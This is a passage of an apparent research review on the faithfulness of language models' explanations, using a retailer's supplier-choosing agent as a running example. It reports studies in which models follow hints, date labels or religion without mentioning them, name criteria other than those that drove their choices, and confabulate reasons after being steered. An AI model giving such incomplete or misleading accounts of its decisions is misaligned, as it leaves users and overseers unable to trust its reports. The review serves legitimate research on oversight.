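Users usually see only the final answer, and most final answers did not mention the hint. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning traces mentioned it about 87.5% of the time and the final answers 28.6%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, though a short answer is also less likely to contain any given keyword. Either way, a retailer who reads only the agent's closing sentence would usually not learn about the hint.

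The test also treats every switch to the hinted answer as caused by the hint. Some models would have switched anyway if asked again without the hint, particularly on questions that were hard for them, and in those cases the hint had no influence to report.

### Judges that follow a label

An AI judge is a language model that compares two answers and picks the better one. Developers use such judges to score other models. The judge's task resembles a purchase because the developer tells it to decide by quality, and each answer can carry a label.

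In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between the texts in 100 pairs of answers to everyday factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They added false labels below each pair, for instance that one text was written in 2025 and the other in 1950, and then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 72% of the time when it was labeled as the newer one and 42% when it was labeled as the older one. Neither model mentioned a label in any of its justifications.

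*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, used six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The two texts in a pair differed, but each text stayed the same when its label changed, so the labels must have caused any consistent shift in verdicts. The researchers reported a verdict shift rate and a cue acknowledgment rate, the share of justifications that refer to the label.

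They define the verdict shift rate as the share of individual verdicts that change when the labels change places. Their tables contain something else, the net difference:

shift = (share choosing the first text when it has label a) − (share choosing it when it has label b)

Suppose swapping the labels changes 50 of 100 verdicts, with 40 going to the text newly labelled 2025 and 10 going against it. The rate as defined is 50%, but the tables would give 30. The number of changed verdicts is therefore at least the net difference, but can be higher. For the same reason, the near-zero figures for gender labels, between −6 and +4, don't establish that the judges ignored gender. A judge could favour women as authors of some stories and men as authors of others, and the changes would cancel.

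The date label caused its largest shift, 71 points, in Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on the stories. At least 71 of the model's 100 verdicts went to whichever story had the recent date, and it never mentioned the date. The stories differed in quality, so this result is more informative than a badge swap between two equal suppliers would be. In most pairs, any difference Claude 3 Haiku detected between the stories wasn't enough to outweigh the date. But nobody deliberately made a story worse to find out when the model would stop choosing the one with the recent date, so the second condition for a surrogate criterion remains untested here.

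Judges that mentioned the date label were still influenced by it. On the factual questions, Gemma 3 27B referred to the date in 46% of its justifications and Qwen3 235B in 57%, and their verdicts shifted by 37 and 32 points. On the stories, the shifts were nearly as large, at 31 and 29 points, but the mentions fell to 0% and 5%. A recent date is a fair reason to trust a scientific explanation but a poor reason to prefer a story, so these two judges may have mentioned it mainly where it sounded like a respectable reason. The other four judges never mentioned the date, even on the factual questions.

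The instructions probably lowered all these rates. For the factual questions, the prompt told the judge to consider correctness and clarity and give only a brief reason, which left little room to mention a label. All six judges are also old models by late 2026.

### When the verdict holds and the reasons move

A label can change a justification without changing the verdict, and counting flipped verdicts would miss it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, propose a causal framework that covers both. Write X for the texts that a judge compares, C for the labels on them, r for the verdict and e for the explanation. The judge is "cue-invariant" if changing C has no effect on either output while X stays fixed:

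Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

Here φ(e) is any measurable property of the explanation, such as how closely its wording fits the label. If a judge violates the first equation, labels change its decisions, whereas if it violates only the second, they change the reasons it gives but not the decision.

The researchers apply this to summaries of a document. In most of the experiments, the same language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was really better. Each judge saw them under five conditions:

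| Condition | Labels |
|---|---|
| Blind | None |
| Truth | The correct source of each summary |
| Flip | The sources exchanged |
| Placebo | A credible badge that carries no information |
| Reveal-After | Exchanged sources first, then the correct ones |

The placebo is the most useful addition for studying surrogate criteria, because an agent that follows an empty badge is making a mistake. An agent that follows a real certificate may not be, since the certificate might carry some information about working conditions.

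The results are harder to interpret than the design. The five judges were small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Tapwal and colleagues measure the influence of labels as the share of movement away from the blind verdicts that went in the direction the label favoured. With a plain prompt, this was 100% for every judge under the true labels and close to zero under the exchanged ones. A judge that followed labels would follow exchanged ones too, so something else may have moved the verdicts, perhaps the mere presence of labels. The measure also doesn't show how many verdicts moved, and would be 100% even if only one verdict in a hundred moved, as long as it moved towards the label.

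Under Reveal-After, the judges with the plain prompt changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases after they saw the correct labels. This suggests that the labels did matter, though being asked to judge again may itself prompt a model to revise. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals and describe their explanation measures as relative diagnostics. The framework is more useful for designing a test than its first results are for understanding how judges behave.

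### Searching for features nobody suspected

All of these tests begin with a feature that a researcher already had in mind. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin and colleagues automate the search. Their pipeline covers three decisions (whom to interview for a job, which loans to approve, and which students to admit) and seven models. For each model and decision, it works as follows:

1. Software sorts the applications into ten groups by similarity and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications and proposes features that might influence a decision, such as the applicant's gender or fluency in Spanish. It doesn't see any of the tested model's answers.
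2. For each feature, a language model writes instructions for adding it to an application and for removing it. These produce pairs of applications that should differ in that feature alone. Another model checks the edits and rejects features whose edits change too much else, which removed 42% of the candidates.
3. The tested model decides on the original applications. If its reasoning cites a feature as a factor in more than 30% of its responses, the pipeline drops that feature, because the model evidently discusses it.
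4. The tested model decides on the edited pairs, starting with 20 applications per group and doubling the number at each stage. The pipeline looks at the pairs where the two decisions differ and drops the feature if the model cites it in more than 30% of them.
5. A statistical test determines whether the remaining features pushed decisions in a consistent direction.

The last step uses McNemar's test, which ignores every pair with two identical decisions. Let b be the number of pairs where the model accepts only the version with the feature, and c the number where it accepts only the version without. The statistic is

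χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose that adding a line about volunteering to 1,000 applications flips 60 decisions from rejection to approval and 30 from approval to rejection. The statistic is (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10. If volunteering made no difference, flips in both directions would be equally likely, and the probability p of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.002. The added line raises the approval rate by (60 − 30) / 1,000, or 3 percentage points.

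A pipeline that tests many features will find some uneven splits by luck, so Arcuschin and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of features tested. Volunteering, with a p of 0.002, would pass if the pipeline tested 20 features (a threshold of 0.0025) but not if it tested 50 (a threshold of 0.001). The pipeline will miss many weak influences as a result, which the researchers accept to reduce false alarms.

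The researchers tested the pipeline by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain features, sometimes secretly and sometimes openly. The pipeline found 85% of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones.

### What the pipeline found

The best-documented case is the effect of religion on Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often than those from majority religions. It cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped, well below the 30% threshold. The pipeline also found influences that nobody had reported for these tasks. QwQ-32B favored Spanish-speaking job applicants by 4 points, although the job description didn't mention languages.

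These effects are real but small. Religion shifted a net 3.7 loan decisions in every 100, compared with the 55 orders in every 100 that the badge shifted in the supplier example. The applicant's finances therefore presumably still settled most cases, although the pipeline didn't vary them. An unverbalised influence of this size raises a legal question about discrimination, but it hasn't replaced creditworthiness as the main criterion.

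The 12.4% figure is a share of all flips, and some of those may be random variation because each model answered each version only once. The figure may therefore understate how often Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion when religion changed its decision. The reported effect and its p-value imply about 350 flips in the religion test, with roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. If the 130 were chance, along with a similar number in the other direction, religion caused only about 90 flips. The model cited religion in about 43 flips. If all 43 were among those 90, it cited religion in nearly half of the cases where religion mattered. That is an extreme assumption, and the real share is probably lower.

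The pipeline also counts a feature as verbalised when the model mentions it only to dismiss it, for example by writing that an applicant's background is "irrelevant to financial underwriting". Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote such remarks, and the pipeline set aside some features because of them. But a model that calls a feature irrelevant and is then influenced by it gives a worse account of its decision than one that doesn't mention the feature.

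Models did discuss many of the features that influenced them. For example, the pipeline set aside geographic proximity and international experience because the models gave them as reasons in hiring decisions. It is unclear how common this was. According to a note to the results, 83% of the table cells without a reported bias fall in this category, but the printed tables show 40 of 131, or 31%. The pipeline also drops the most frequently cited features before it tests their influence, so it can't show how many of those features changed decisions.

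### Can an explanation be faithful if it omits the hint?

Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning shouldn't count as an explanation of a model's answer without further checks. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning and found 217 whose methods or safety arguments rely on the reasoning being an accurate account of the model's computation. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did.

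They set four requirements for a faithful explanation. Its steps must be relevant, so that negating one would affect the answer. The answer must depend on the steps. The explanation must be complete, meaning it includes every critical cause. And the reasoning must be sound by the standards of the task. The last requirement fits badly with the others, as they partly concede, because a model can reason poorly and still report its reasoning accurately. Reasoning that omits a decisive hint fails the completeness requirement.

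*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes this use of hint tests, arguing that a trace can be faithful even if it never mentions the hint. Its own experiment follows the usual design. A line at the top of each question attributes an answer to a Stanford professor, and the analysis covers only the cases where the model switches to that answer.

The loan officer that learned to decide by nationality shows how both sides could have a point. Its recommendations depended largely on its written reasoning, but that reasoning was badly incomplete because it gave no sign that nationality had slanted it. The reasoning is fairly faithful if "faithful" means that the written steps drive the answer, but not if it means that all the important causes appear in the text.

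The disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest. Barez and colleagues don't require a trace to report every internal computation, and they accept that reasoning can help people monitor a model, especially on hard tasks where the model can't reach the answer without it. They also acknowledge the warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of it is dangerous.

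Completeness is the requirement that matters to a retailer who wants to know why the agent chose Supplier A. If the trace leads step by step to the order but leaves out the badge, the retailer will look for the problem in the wrong place. The opposing argument is still useful as a warning to testers not to conclude, just because the agent never mentions the badge, that its remarks about wages had no effect on the order. A tester would have to change the wages to find out.

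### Mentions without influence

Mentioning a feature doesn't prove that it changed the decision, either. In Marioriyad and colleagues' second study, the judges Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% and 46% of their justifications on factual questions, but swapping the ethnicity labels produced net shifts of only 0 and −3 points. Either the labels didn't influence these judges, or their effects cancelled out across the pairs.

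Asking models to disclose hints can also produce false reports. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models in December 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With an ordinary prompt, the models mentioned a planted hint in 20.7% of trials. When told to look for hints and report them, they did so in 100% of trials, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of trials on questions that had none. Their accuracy fell by 15.9 points and they followed misleading hints more often, so the instruction changed their decisions as well as their explanations.

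In Mehta's percentages, a response counts as mentioning a hint if it contains any of a list of expressions, such as "hint", "metadata" or "notice". A model that wrote "I see no hints in this question" would therefore have counted as reporting one, so the true share of false reports may be much lower than 68.2%. The 20.7% isn't comparable with Young's rates because it covers all trials, including those where the model ignored the hint and so had no influence to disclose.

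Mehta later asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, and 99.4% of the answers were yes. Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them. But the hints were still in the conversation when Mehta asked, so a model could have noticed them only then.

### Edits that change more than one thing

A swap test depends on the quality of its edits. Changing an applicant's first name to signal gender may also suggest a different age or social class. In the religion test, one edit gave an applicant called Miguel Garcia a Hindu affiliation, and a model might react to that unusual combination rather than to the religion. Language models wrote most of the edits for the Blind Spot pipeline, and the model that screened them was within one rating point of human raters only 80% of the time.

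The supplier test has this problem as well. Moving the badge from A to B changes both listings, so the 55 points combine the effect of A losing the badge with the effect of B gaining it. A version in which neither supplier has a badge would separate the two effects. The badge also adds colour and text to the listing, and an agent might favour any listing with more on it. The tester can check this with a placebo badge of the same size and colour that reads "Listed since 2019". If A gains as many orders from the placebo as from "Fair Work Certified", the agent was not responding to certification.

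## Can the criterion in use be worked out from many choices?

If an agent has made hundreds of similar choices, a statistical model can estimate how much each feature influenced them, and an investigator can compare the result with the reasons the agent gave. The two often differ. But the comparison covers only the features that the investigator recorded. Other experiments have also found that AI models' explanations do help an observer predict what the models will choose next.

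Fitting a model to past choices is mainly useful when nobody can rerun the agent for a swap test.

### Weights from past choices

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Gabriel Freedman and Francesca Toni had language models choose between pairs of options. In one set of problems, the options were drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, adherence and durability, and the model had to pick the one that would most improve patients' outcomes over five years. Two other sets covered public policies and software. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. The model replied with a letter and the single attribute that had mattered most, such as "A. Safety."

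The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices on 400 problems. They coded the three levels as −1, 0 and 1. If d_f is option A's level minus option B's on attribute f, the regression finds the weights β_f that best fit

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + Σ β_f d_f)))

The constant β₀ absorbs any general preference for whichever option is labeled A. Each attribute contributes β_f d_f to the choice, and the revealed driver is the attribute that contributes most toward the option the regression predicts.

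Here is a case with invented weights and β₀ set to zero:

| Attribute | Weight | A's level minus B's | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Safety | 0.8 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Adherence | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Durability | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 1.2, so the model should choose A with a probability of about 0.77, and the revealed driver is efficacy. If both drugs had medium efficacy, the total would fall to zero and the model would be equally likely to choose either. If they had equal adherence instead, the total would be 0.4 and the model would still choose A about 60% of the time. A model that answers "A. Adherence." has therefore named a criterion other than the revealed driver. The answer is understandable because A's lead is widest on adherence, but this model's earlier choices show that it gives adherence little weight.

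### Predictable choices, less predictable reasons

Freedman and Toni tested the regressions on 100 new problems from each set. They used GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, all fairly small models, each with and without extended reasoning. The regressions predicted 80.4% of the choices, while adding up the attributes with equal weights predicted 69.2%.

The regressions could hardly have done much better, because the models were inconsistent. When the researchers reordered the attributes, swapped the labels A and B, or repeated the question, two answers to the same problem agreed only 73.3% of the time. At that rate, even predicting the most common answer to each problem would be right at most about 84% of the time.

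The attribute that the model named matched the revealed driver in 61.0% of cases. This figure overstates the mismatch, because the revealed driver has to favour the option that the regression predicts, and about a fifth of the predictions were wrong. If the regression predicts A but the model picks B and names safety, which favours B, then safety can't match the revealed driver, even if it was the reason for the choice.

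A second analysis avoids this problem by taking the driver from the option the model picked. The model named a different attribute 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions were closest, and 11.0% of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart. If disagreement fell steadily between these extremes, overall agreement was between 66% and 81%. The 11.0% is more troubling, because one attribute clearly stood out in those cases and the model still named another.

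Some of the disagreement comes from models changing their reasons. Two answers to the same problem named the same attribute only 62.4% of the time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that, because of such variation, a single run isn't definitive evidence of whether an explanation is faithful.

With extended reasoning, three of the four models named the revealed driver more often in every set of problems. The largest gain was GPT-5-nano's on policies, from 55.4% to 75.0%. Ministral's agreement fell, but its reasoning version is a separately trained model whose choices were also harder to predict. Asking a model in a new conversation to score how decisive each attribute was gave 61.3% agreement overall, about the same as asking it to name one.

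### Which attribute changes the choice?

When the regression identifies a different attribute from the one the model named, the regression could be wrong. To check, Freedman and Toni removed attributes from the problems in three of their settings and asked the models to choose again. In the 314 cases where the model had named something other than the revealed driver, removing the revealed driver changed the choice 59.2% of the time, while removing the named attribute changed it 36.0% of the time. Setting the attribute to medium for both options instead gave similar results, 59.6% and 30.6%.

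Some choices would have changed anyway, since the models often gave different answers to the same problem. But that inconsistency affects both figures and is unlikely to explain such a large gap between them. The regression was usually a better guide to the models' choices than the attributes they named. Still, a third of the choices changed without the named attribute, so the attributes the models named were also somewhat informative.

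None of this amounts to a surrogate criterion, because all four attributes are relevant to the patient's outcome and equally easy to see. If a model decides by efficacy and its explanation cites adherence, the explanation misstates the model's priorities, but the model hasn't replaced the patient's welfare with something easier to check.

Two control versions of the drug problems come closer, replacing durability with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named these attributes in at most 0.3% of cases, and the regression identified them as the driver in at most 1.6%. So these surface features rarely drove the choices, at least when real evidence was next to them. A "Fair Work Certified" badge is a more tempting cue than a thick border, because it looks like evidence of the value.

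A regression could test for a surrogate criterion if its attributes included both the badge and the labour record. A regression fitted to the invented order rates of the agent that mostly followed the badge would give the badge about four times the weight of the record. *JudgeProfile* (2026) estimates such weights for AI judges across 87 attributes and finds that Gemma 3 27B weights empathy more heavily than correctness. Whether this is a substitution depends on what the judge was supposed to value.

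### The cost of a missed diagnosis

A model may also misreport how it weighs one mistake against another. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave models descriptions of patients and asked them to diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate prompt, the model estimated the probability p that the patient had the disease. If c_FP is the cost of a false alarm, c_FN the cost of a missed case and c_D the cost of deferring, the expected costs are

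diagnose: (1 − p) × c_FP

rule out: p × c_FN

defer: c_D

If a patient has a 20% chance of having the disease and the model can't defer, its choice depends on how it weighs the two possible errors. Counting a false alarm as a loss of 1, a model that treats a missed case as five times as bad should diagnose the disease, because the expected loss is 0.8, against 1.0 for ruling it out. If it treats a missed case as three times as bad, it should rule the disease out, because the expected loss of doing so is only 0.6. Enough decisions at different probabilities therefore reveal the ratio between the two losses, though not their absolute size.

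The researchers estimated these ratios for DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, then asked the models what ratios they would use. The ratios that the models reported for a type of diagnosis accounted for 24% to 58% of their decisions, while the estimated ratios accounted for 61% to 82%. The models often exaggerated how much worse they considered a missed case than a false alarm.

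The comparison somewhat favours the fitted ratios because they appear to have been fitted to the same decisions they are used to explain. Some models also deferred in almost every case of a given type. A regression can match such a model just by assigning deferral a low penalty, so the match is weak evidence of how the model weighs the two kinds of error.

The fitted weights also changed with the prompt. When Yamin and colleagues added each model's own probability estimate to the description of the same patient, the models became more decisive, as if they now put more weight on avoiding deferral. Weights fitted on one kind of prompt may therefore not hold for another.

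### What a log of orders can hide

Suppose the retailer has a log of its agent's past orders, with the wages, audits and badges of the available suppliers, and wants to know whether the badge determined which suppliers the agent chose. The retailer faces several problems that Freedman and Toni could avoid because they invented their options.

In a real market, certified suppliers may also tend to pay higher wages. If the badge and high wages nearly always occur together, the retailer can't tell from the log which of them the agent followed. A correlation of 0.95 between two attributes makes their estimated weights about three times as uncertain as with no correlation, so the retailer would need roughly ten times as many orders to reach the same precision.

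The result is worse if the log doesn't record the badge. An agent that chooses by the badge will then appear to choose by wages, because the suppliers it picks pay well. The regression would seem to confirm the agent's claim that it chose suppliers because they treat workers fairly. Testing the regression on new orders wouldn't expose the error, since wages would still predict the agent's choices as long as certified suppliers paid better. The agent could also be choosing by position on the page, which an ordinary purchase log is unlikely to record.

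Using a single set of weights also means assuming that the agent decides the same way each time. If it reads the labour records for large orders but goes by the badge for small ones, the average weights will describe neither method. The assumption made little difference in the drug, policy and software problems. When Freedman and Toni tried a model that allowed attributes to interact, its predictions were barely better and it identified the same driver in 92.5% of cases. But their problems all had the same form, and a retailer's orders will vary more.

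The precision of the estimated weights also depends on the number of choices. Each regression in the study used 4,800 answers to estimate four weights. To estimate roughly what a retailer could learn from fewer, suppose the suppliers differ by one level on every attribute and the attributes are uncorrelated. With 40 orders, the 95% margin of error on each weight would be about ±0.7, too wide to tell a weight of 1.2 from one of 0.8. With 400 orders, it would be about ±0.2, narrow enough to tell them apart.

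### General principles and particular choices

Another approach is to ask a model for its general principles and see whether its choices follow them. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions, each with several concrete scenarios. They measured how often a model endorsed a principle across ten wordings of the question, and how often it followed that principle in the scenarios. If a model endorses the principle in nine of the ten wordings and follows it in half the scenarios, the deviation is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old models.

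One case resembles the omissions that swap tests find. GPT-4.1 agreed that people put looks before money when choosing a partner. When it played Peter, an attractive man who earns $80,000, it chose a very attractive woman earning $70,000 over an average-looking one earning $90,000. When it played Kate, who has the same looks and income, it chose the average-looking man with the higher salary. It justified Kate's choice with stability and compatibility and didn't mention gender, the only thing that had changed.

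The case is better evidence that the explanation was incomplete than that the model broke a principle. The general question was about what people do, so the answer didn't express the model's own preference, and the model may have been predicting what a typical Kate would want. Other deviations look reasonable. GPT-4.1's answers allowed sacrificing one person to save five, but not steering a car into two people to save five, and many people would draw a line somewhere between one and five.

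The size of the gap also depends on which answers the model may give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 models' general rankings of 16 values with the rankings implied by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick one value in every general comparison, the correlation between its two rankings was about 0.2. When it could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the general questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because its weak preferences dropped out of the ranking. When models could give the same answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell close to zero or below for many of them, because they declined to take sides so often that few choices remained from which to rank their values.

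This casts doubt on Gu and colleagues' decision to exclude Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave neutral answers to 84% of their general questions. A model that answers "it depends" and then chooses differently in different situations hasn't contradicted itself. An agent's justification for a particular order is easier to check in this respect, because it is about the choice the agent made.

### Sharing the blame

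A model can also be asked to account for an outcome afterwards. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, had pairs of agents play a foraging game that 764 people had already played. Each player picked one of nine locations, and those further along offered larger rewards but more danger from a predator. The pair ended up halfway between their two choices and shared the result. Each player then divided the credit or blame between themselves and their partner.

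The researchers fitted a model to each player's choices to estimate how much weight the player gave to the partner's outcome. They also measured the player's egocentric bias, or how much more credit it claimed for successes than blame for failures. People who gave more weight to their partner's outcome showed less of this bias, with a correlation of −0.25. For the agents, the correlation was −0.15, and it shrank to −0.04 after the researchers controlled for the distance between the partners' choices. An agent's division of credit and blame was therefore almost no help in predicting how much weight it gave to its partner's outcome.

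Okada and colleagues caution against relying on agents' self-reports for oversight, but their evidence is limited. All 800 agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B with assigned attitudes to risk, and their reports divided blame rather than giving reasons for a choice. The relationship between reports and behaviour was weak in people too. The agents' reports also had some relation to their behaviour, since the agents took more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice, much as people did.

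### Does an explanation help anyone predict the next choice?

The tests described so far compare a model's stated reasons with a researcher's estimate of the real ones. Counterfactual simulatability does not need this estimate. An observer sees a model's answer and predicts what the model will do in a slightly different case, once with the model's explanation and once without it. If the explanation describes how the model decides, it should improve the prediction. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use counterfactual simulatability as a training signal.

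Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models this way, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered yes-or-no questions drawn mostly from real records, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. Five language models, some of them also among the 18 tested, acted as observers. Each of the 7,000 test pairs combined a case with another that differed from it in one or two features. The researchers scored explanations by the share of the possible improvement they delivered:

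gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the best explanations reduced the observers' errors by about a third. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models answered inconsistently. Even with perfect knowledge of Qwen3-32B's usual answers, the gain would have been 77.8%, compared with 35.6% with its explanations.

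This is good evidence that the explanations contain useful information. It doesn't conflict with the regression results, because an explanation that mentions a real but secondary consideration can still improve a prediction. But the information needn't come from the model's insight into itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another developer's model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so the substitutes provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

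Most of the gain came from reasoning that another capable model could have supplied. The small remaining advantage appeared in all five model families, which suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider can't see. In the families that reason at length, this information might come from their reasoning traces, but the Gemma models, which don't reason before answering, had an advantage too.

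Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle required continuing in both cases, so this is a shifting standard like those found in loan decisions.

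In the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex or race, so hidden social bias doesn't seem to be the usual cause. The models may have had trouble describing how they used the most relevant features. The gains varied by subject, from 42.8% for diabetes to 6.0% for moral dilemmas. An order that depends on fairness is probably more like the dilemmas, so the average gain may be too high an estimate for it.

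In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that both people and AI judges predicted a model's answers to follow-up questions better after reading its explanations. The study used older models such as GPT-4. A weaker AI judge improved by about 30 percentage points, and a stronger one, which needed less help, improved by about 15. The benefit also depended on how the researchers altered the questions, which matters a great deal for surrogate criteria.

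Mayne and colleagues chose test cases that occur in real data, to keep them realistic. But suppose that in 90% of realistic cases, the supplier with the badge also has the better labour record. The agent always follows the badge but writes that it chose the supplier for its fair treatment of workers. An observer who believes this will use the labour records to predict each order, and will be right 90% of the time. If the observer would have been right 70% of the time without the justification, the gain is 0.20 / 0.30, or 67%, well above the score of any model in the study. Yet the justification names the wrong criterion, and the observer will predict wrongly in the 10% of cases where the badge and the better record belong to different suppliers.

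## What do a model's internal activations show?

Researchers can often predict a small language model's answer from its internal activity before it writes any reasoning. They can also make the model switch answers by altering that activity, and it then often invents reasons for the new answer. These experiments suggest that a justification can follow a decision the model was already likely to make. They don't show that an agent has replaced a stated value with a surrogate criterion, because nobody appears to have tested the value and the proxy separately in an agent's internal activity.

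### Reading and changing activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Anyone who can run the model on their own computers can record and change these numbers.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. To build one for the "Fair Work Certified" badge, a researcher would run the model on many supplier listings, some with the badge and some without, and record the activations h at one layer. Training then finds weights w and a constant b that make the score

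score = w · h + b

high for listings with the badge and low for the rest. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) uses a probe of this kind to score simulated people on traits such as their appetite for risk.

Steering means changing the activations while the model runs and watching what happens to its output. The researcher chooses a direction v, such as the average activations for "yes" answers minus the average for "no" answers, and adds some multiple α of it:

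h′ = h + αv

A positive α then pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no".

Steering a model by changing its activations gives stronger evidence than decoding information from them with a probe, because a model can represent something it doesn't use. An agent that has read Supplier A's listing will probably represent the badge in its activations, even if it decides by wages. If changing that representation changes the order, the order depends on something the researcher changed.

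### An answer before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with roughly 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sports was plausible. For each model and task, the researchers built a probe from 500 questions, using the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. They then used the probe to predict the model's final answers to 500 new questions.

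The table gives averages over the five models. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random "yes" case higher than a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column compares the models' accuracy with and without written reasoning.

| Task | AUC of the probe | Gain in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 points |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
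| Sports | 0.910 | 9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 points |

The probes were nearly perfect on the two tasks where reasoning hardly helped, as one would expect if the models had little left to work out. On logical deduction, however, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24.2 points) and also had the most accurate probe (0.878).

The probes probably detected the answer the model was about to give rather than the correct answer to each question. Qwen 2.5 7B got 13% of the anachronism questions wrong, but the AUC of its probe still rounded to 1.000. A probe that detected only whether the sentence contained an anachronism would have misranked many of those cases and scored about 0.9 at most.

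When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of correct answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they inserted misleading reasoning instead, between 52% and 78% of the answers about anachronisms changed, depending on the model. The models could answer those questions without the reasoning, but they often changed their answers when the reasoning contradicted them.

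### Reasons for an answer the model was pushed towards

Cox and colleagues then took questions that the models had answered correctly and steered the models towards the opposite answer at every token they wrote. For comparison, they also steered with random vectors of the same length, at right angles to the probe's direction. A strong enough push in any direction damages a model's reasoning, and a model that is guessing on yes-or-no questions would change about half its answers. With random steering, the share of answers that changed levelled off near 50%. Steering along the probe's direction changed answers more often for every model and task, and the difference was clearest in the two largest models.

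The reasoning changed in two main ways. In what the researchers call confabulation, the model invents a premise that supports the new answer. One model, steered towards calling a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible, wrote that he is a basketball player. In non-entailment, the premises are true but don't support the conclusion. Another model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, but then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

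GPT-5-mini classified the traces in which steering had produced a wrong answer. In a sample of 200 that the researchers used to check its consistency, it labelled 108 as both confabulation and non-entailment, 47 as confabulation only, 40 as non-entailment only, and five as sound. On a second run it gave the same label 81.5% of the time, so these counts are approximate.

The 108 traces complicate the researchers' reply to one alternative explanation, that steering changes answers by damaging the model's reasoning. They reply that random directions had less effect, and that inventing a premise to fit a conclusion takes intact reasoning. This is a fair argument about the 47 confabulated traces, but many of the others probably do reflect damage, especially since incoherent reasoning became more common as the steering got stronger.

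Steering might also change the reasoning first, which then changes the answer. Cox and colleagues argue against this by citing the non-entailment cases, in which the answer changed although the written premises still supported the old one. But this explanation does predict confabulation, so steering may change the answer through the reasoning in some cases and directly in others.

Steering may also have simply made the word "yes" or "no" more likely, since the researchers kept steering while the model wrote its answer. They acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Stopping the steering before the final answer would help. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) includes a first comparison of this kind, which applies steering only during the model's deliberation.

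What the probe's direction represents is also uncertain. Cox and colleagues found that the words most closely associated with it tended to be general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms, rather than answer labels. They conclude that the direction probably captures a concept from which the answer follows. In the supplier case, a direction that predicts "order from A" might likewise represent "certified", "reputable" or "good employer", and the retailer asked only for the last.

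### Deciding whether to use a tool

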